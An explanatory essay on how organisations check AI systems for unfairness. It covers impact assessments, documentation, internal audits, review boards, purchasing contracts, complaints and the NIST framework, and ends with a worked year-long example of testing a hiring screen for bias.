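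There is little evidence that impact assessments work. Deng and colleagues describe a template that researchers designed with developers and compliance specialists, who praised it as practical and well matched to the EU's AI Act. This suggests that people would use the template, but nobody measured whether using it made AI systems fairer. Impact assessments may also be rare. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who build, use or evaluate AI in companies, governments, universities and charities. Only two, both in finance, reported impact assessments or external audits.

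Even careful assessors can fail to recognise a problem. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking, a field where commitment to the cause is rarely in doubt. They argue that poor implementation only partly explains why companies fail to live up to their principles, because people's professions and institutions also shape which problems they notice. For example, some features of escort adverts that software treats as signs of trafficking also appear in adverts for consensual sex work. An engineer may see a data quality problem, while a support worker may see that police could question people who have done nothing wrong. An assessment should therefore include people from several professions, and preferably some of those the system will be used to judge.

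Documentation keeps the answers available to people who join later. A model card describes a model, and a *datasheet* describes a dataset's contents and how they were collected. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which a team could not interpret its own results because notes on features and measures were missing. Documentation has since become more common, but standards differ between teams, it is often unclear who must keep it current, and models change faster than their descriptions. An outdated model card can be worse than none if a buyer relies on it.

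### An internal audit, step by step

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for an *internal audit*, in which employees who did not build a system examine it before launch. Internal auditors can ask for training data and earlier versions of the model and interview the engineers, whereas outside auditors can often see only the model's outputs. The paper applies the procedure to an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and an imaginary tool that screens reports of child abuse.

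1. *Scoping.* The auditors establish the system's purpose and the principles it has to meet, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The booth might annoy or exclude customers. Mistakes by the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.
2. *Mapping.* They record who is responsible for each part, interview the staff, and start a *failure modes and effects analysis*, an engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. The booth could fail autistic customers or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less usual.
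3. *Collecting documents.* They check that the model card, the datasheet and other records exist, and have the product team write any that are missing. The datasheet for the booth's training photographs shows that about 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger.
4. *Testing.* They try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the original principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. All the documents go into a *design history file*, an idea from the medical device industry, which lets somebody reconstruct the decisions later. The company might launch the booth after retraining the model and letting customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

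The best feature of this procedure is that the auditors decide what could go wrong before they see any scores, so they can question the purpose or target of a model that performs well. Its weakest point is that it sets no threshold for how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that engineers will want one, but leave it to future standards. They also don't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. Because both projects are imaginary, the paper has no evidence that audited products do less harm.

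Internal auditors also share their employer's interests, as Raji and colleagues admit, and an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. The design history file offers some protection, because an outside auditor or regulator can later use the file to compare what the internal auditors found with what the company did.

### Review boards with and without power

Somebody has to act on an audit, and in some organisations a review board does. Eight of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked with such a board. Four of the boards were in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

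Five of the eight boards could approve or reject a system. Both finance boards decided by consensus, and the three health boards with this power used a majority vote, a unanimous vote or a decision by the chairs. The technology board, the government board and the remaining health board could only advise. The government board met four times a year, which would be too infrequent for reviewing software that changes every month.

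Reviews took from minutes to more than a year. A low-risk model at one finance company could get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. At one health organisation, a tool that worked with electronic patient records went through several checkpoints that each took three to seven weeks. Staff will be tempted to avoid a board that puts every system through a long review, so it makes sense to match the depth of review to the risk.

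Nearly all the interviewees found it hard to define success. Boards counted registered tools, completed reviews or overdue findings, and one finance interviewee pointed to the absence of public failures. None had a clear threshold for success. A count of reviews shows that a board is busy, but it would be more useful to know how many systems the board changed or stopped, and how many faults came to light later in systems it had approved. One health board counted the problems it caught before launch. Recording such problems could also protect the staff involved, because companies tend to cut their jobs early when nobody can show what they prevented.

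Four organisations each gave one person authority over approvals. One person can decide faster than a board, and everyone knows who is responsible. Interviewees worried about that person's limited knowledge, conflicts of interest and eventual departure. A sensible compromise is to let a named person stop a release at once but require a board's agreement before it resumes.

Hadley and colleagues consider review boards among the more effective arrangements, but they base this on interviews, not a comparison of outcomes. They recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness in AI, so boards are probably less common elsewhere. The interviews took place in mid-2023, before many organisations had much experience with language models.

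### Purchasing terms and complaints

A company that buys its models can use the contract to achieve much of what an internal audit would. The contract can entitle the buyer to see test results, be told about changes, run its own tests and keep the old version if the new one fails. The US government's new purchasing terms show that a large buyer can ask for some of these rights.

Seven of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees named vendors and purchasing as a problem. Vendors had no standard way to report their tests, and nobody was sure who would be liable for harm. These problems are harder with language models because several firms may contribute to one product. The firm that wants to test for bias may lack the necessary personal data, and the firm with that data may know little about how the model works.

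A contract also needs somebody to enforce it, so a buyer that manages its contracts poorly would gain little from an extra clause about bias. New York City spent $100 million on MyCity, a system meant to simplify access to city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* concludes that the city managed both the project and its contracts poorly.

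Complaints and incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Deng and colleagues found that more companies now pass users' reports from customer service to the people who audit models, and keep databases of failures. But most of these channels are meant for ordinary product problems, so a report of unfair treatment may be classified as general customer dissatisfaction. Many people also never learn that a model judged them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of fairness. Even a single complaint can justify a full investigation if it is detailed.

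### How NIST's framework connects them

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a way to organise all these tools by dividing the work into four functions. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

*Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and authority, including the owner of a check, the review board and the purchasing rules. *Map* means working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, through the inventory and the impact assessment. *Measure* covers the tests and the internal audit. *Manage* means acting on the results, such as by refusing a release, repairing a fault or answering a complaint. Documentation connects the four, because people who measure a risk need to know what their colleagues mapped, and those who manage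 it need to know what the tests found.

An organisation can use the functions to identify what its checks lack. The advisory boards that Hadley and colleagues describe could examine systems but had no authority to manage the risks they found. New York City has a steering committee and guidance, which are part of Govern, but its inventory is incomplete, so it can't map the risks of the tools it has missed. However, neither the framework nor the ISO standard for AI management sets a maximum gap between groups, so a company can follow the framework and still have an unfair model.

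The framework is also about to change. In July 2025 a White House plan told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft of version 2.0 for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but renames the framework the SI Risk Management Framework (SI stands for "super intelligence"). An employer that writes its own bias tests and thresholds into its procedures will not have to reconsider them whenever a new government changes the guidance.

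### A year with the hiring screen

Suppose a company with 40,000 applicants a year wants to buy the hiring screen in January. The purchase triggers the check, and the head of recruitment becomes the screen's owner and adds it to the inventory. The contract requires the vendor to share its test results, give 30 days' notice of any change and keep the old version running for six months.

During the impact assessment, the company asks what "qualified" means and learns that the vendor used managers' ratings. It therefore asks assessors who don't know the applicants' groups to judge work samples from 2,000 past applicants, and uses their judgements as the labels for its test. The screen selects 80% of the qualified applicants in both A and B, which meets the company's limit of a five-point gap. But it selects 50% of all applicants in A and 20% in B, a ratio of 0.4. The company's rules send any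 ratio below 0.8 to its lawyers, who ask for evidence that the work samples reflect the job and a search for an equally good alternative.

The company also runs a paired test with 5,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name. It has decided in advance that the screen passes if the 90% confidence interval for the gap in selection rates lies within one percentage point of zero. The screen selects only the application with the white name in 150 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 140. The gap is 0.2 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the screen passes. The director of human resources, who can refuse the launch, approves it in March after the lawyers have their evidence and the search has found nothing better.

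In June the vendor announces an update, and the owner repeats the test. The new version selects only the white name in 210 pairs and only the Black name in 120. The gap is (210 − 120)/5,000 = 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.2 to 2.4, so the update fails the test. The company stays on the old version while the vendor looks for the cause.

In September a rejected woman from group B complains that the screen ignored her experience. The owner checks the March test records for women in B separately and finds that the screen had identified only 60% of those who were qualified. The owner suspends automatic rejections, and recruiters read every application. At five minutes each, 3,300 applications a month take about 280 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Lowering the cut-off just for women in B would probably be unlawful, so the company asks the vendor to repair the model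 and adds combinations of groups to its permanent test. When the head of recruitment leaves in November, the successor can repeat that test from the record.

A firm with 40 employees and 200 applicants a year can't do all this. Its office manager is responsible for the check, a director can stop the firm from using the screen, and the record fits on two pages. With perhaps 20 qualified applicants in a group, the firm can't reliably measure what share of them the screen identifies. It could run a large paired test with invented applications, if the vendor allows it and someone at the firm knows how, but it will more likely depend on the vendor's results. It also has little power to negotiate a contract, unless it buys through a trade association.

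When the vendor updates the model in June, the small firm asks for new test results and switches the screen off if it gets none. When an applicant complains in September, the director reads the application again. The firm should also ask whether it needs the screen. Reading 200 applications at five minutes each takes about 17 hours a year, probably less than checking the software properly would. Human readers have biases too, but the firm would be responsible for judging those with or without the screen.

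### Regulation, customers and profit

These checks need support from senior staff. Thirteen of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed described a tension between this work and profit, the most common difficulty they raised. Deng and colleagues found that staff try to win support by making the work easier, or by appealing to regulation, customer demand, or long-term profit and reputation.

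Regulation has the best evidence behind it as a way to make checks routine. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy came first in all of them, which Deng and colleagues attribute to existing privacy law. In Hadley and colleagues' interviews, the boards with the power to reject a system were all in health and finance, two heavily regulated sectors. Companies also prepare for laws before they take effect, although repeated postponements like those in the EU and Colorado may lead them to wait.

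Regulation alone isn't enough. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, health and human resources in which companies formally required fairness testing but did not assign it to people with the necessary skills. Regulation may work better when supervisors examine the results of a procedure than when the law only requires the procedure. The samples are too small to settle this, but it fits Edelman's account of personnel departments.

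Specific requests from customers can be persuasive. In some of the studies, work on explaining models gained support once staff could show that buyers wanted it. An employer that refuses to buy screening software without test results gives the vendor an immediate reason to produce them. But the vendor's customers are employers, and the people with the most to lose are applicants, who don't choose the software and can't switch to another vendor.

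Profit is the least reliable motive for these checks. A discriminatory model can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of good candidates, so a careful company may save money in the long run. Two of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees, in finance and health, said their organisations would not compromise on the checks even when they were expensive. But others expected the checks to be vulnerable in a downturn, and Deng and colleagues report that some companies act only when ethics and business interests agree. A hospital, for example, could have a financial reason to keep cost as the target of the health-risk algorithm.

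Regulators and large customers can discourage box-ticking by asking companies what they did with the results of their checks. Deng and colleagues recommend that laws require organisations to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. A company could answer by describing an update it rejected in June and a fault it found in September, which a completed form alone would not show.
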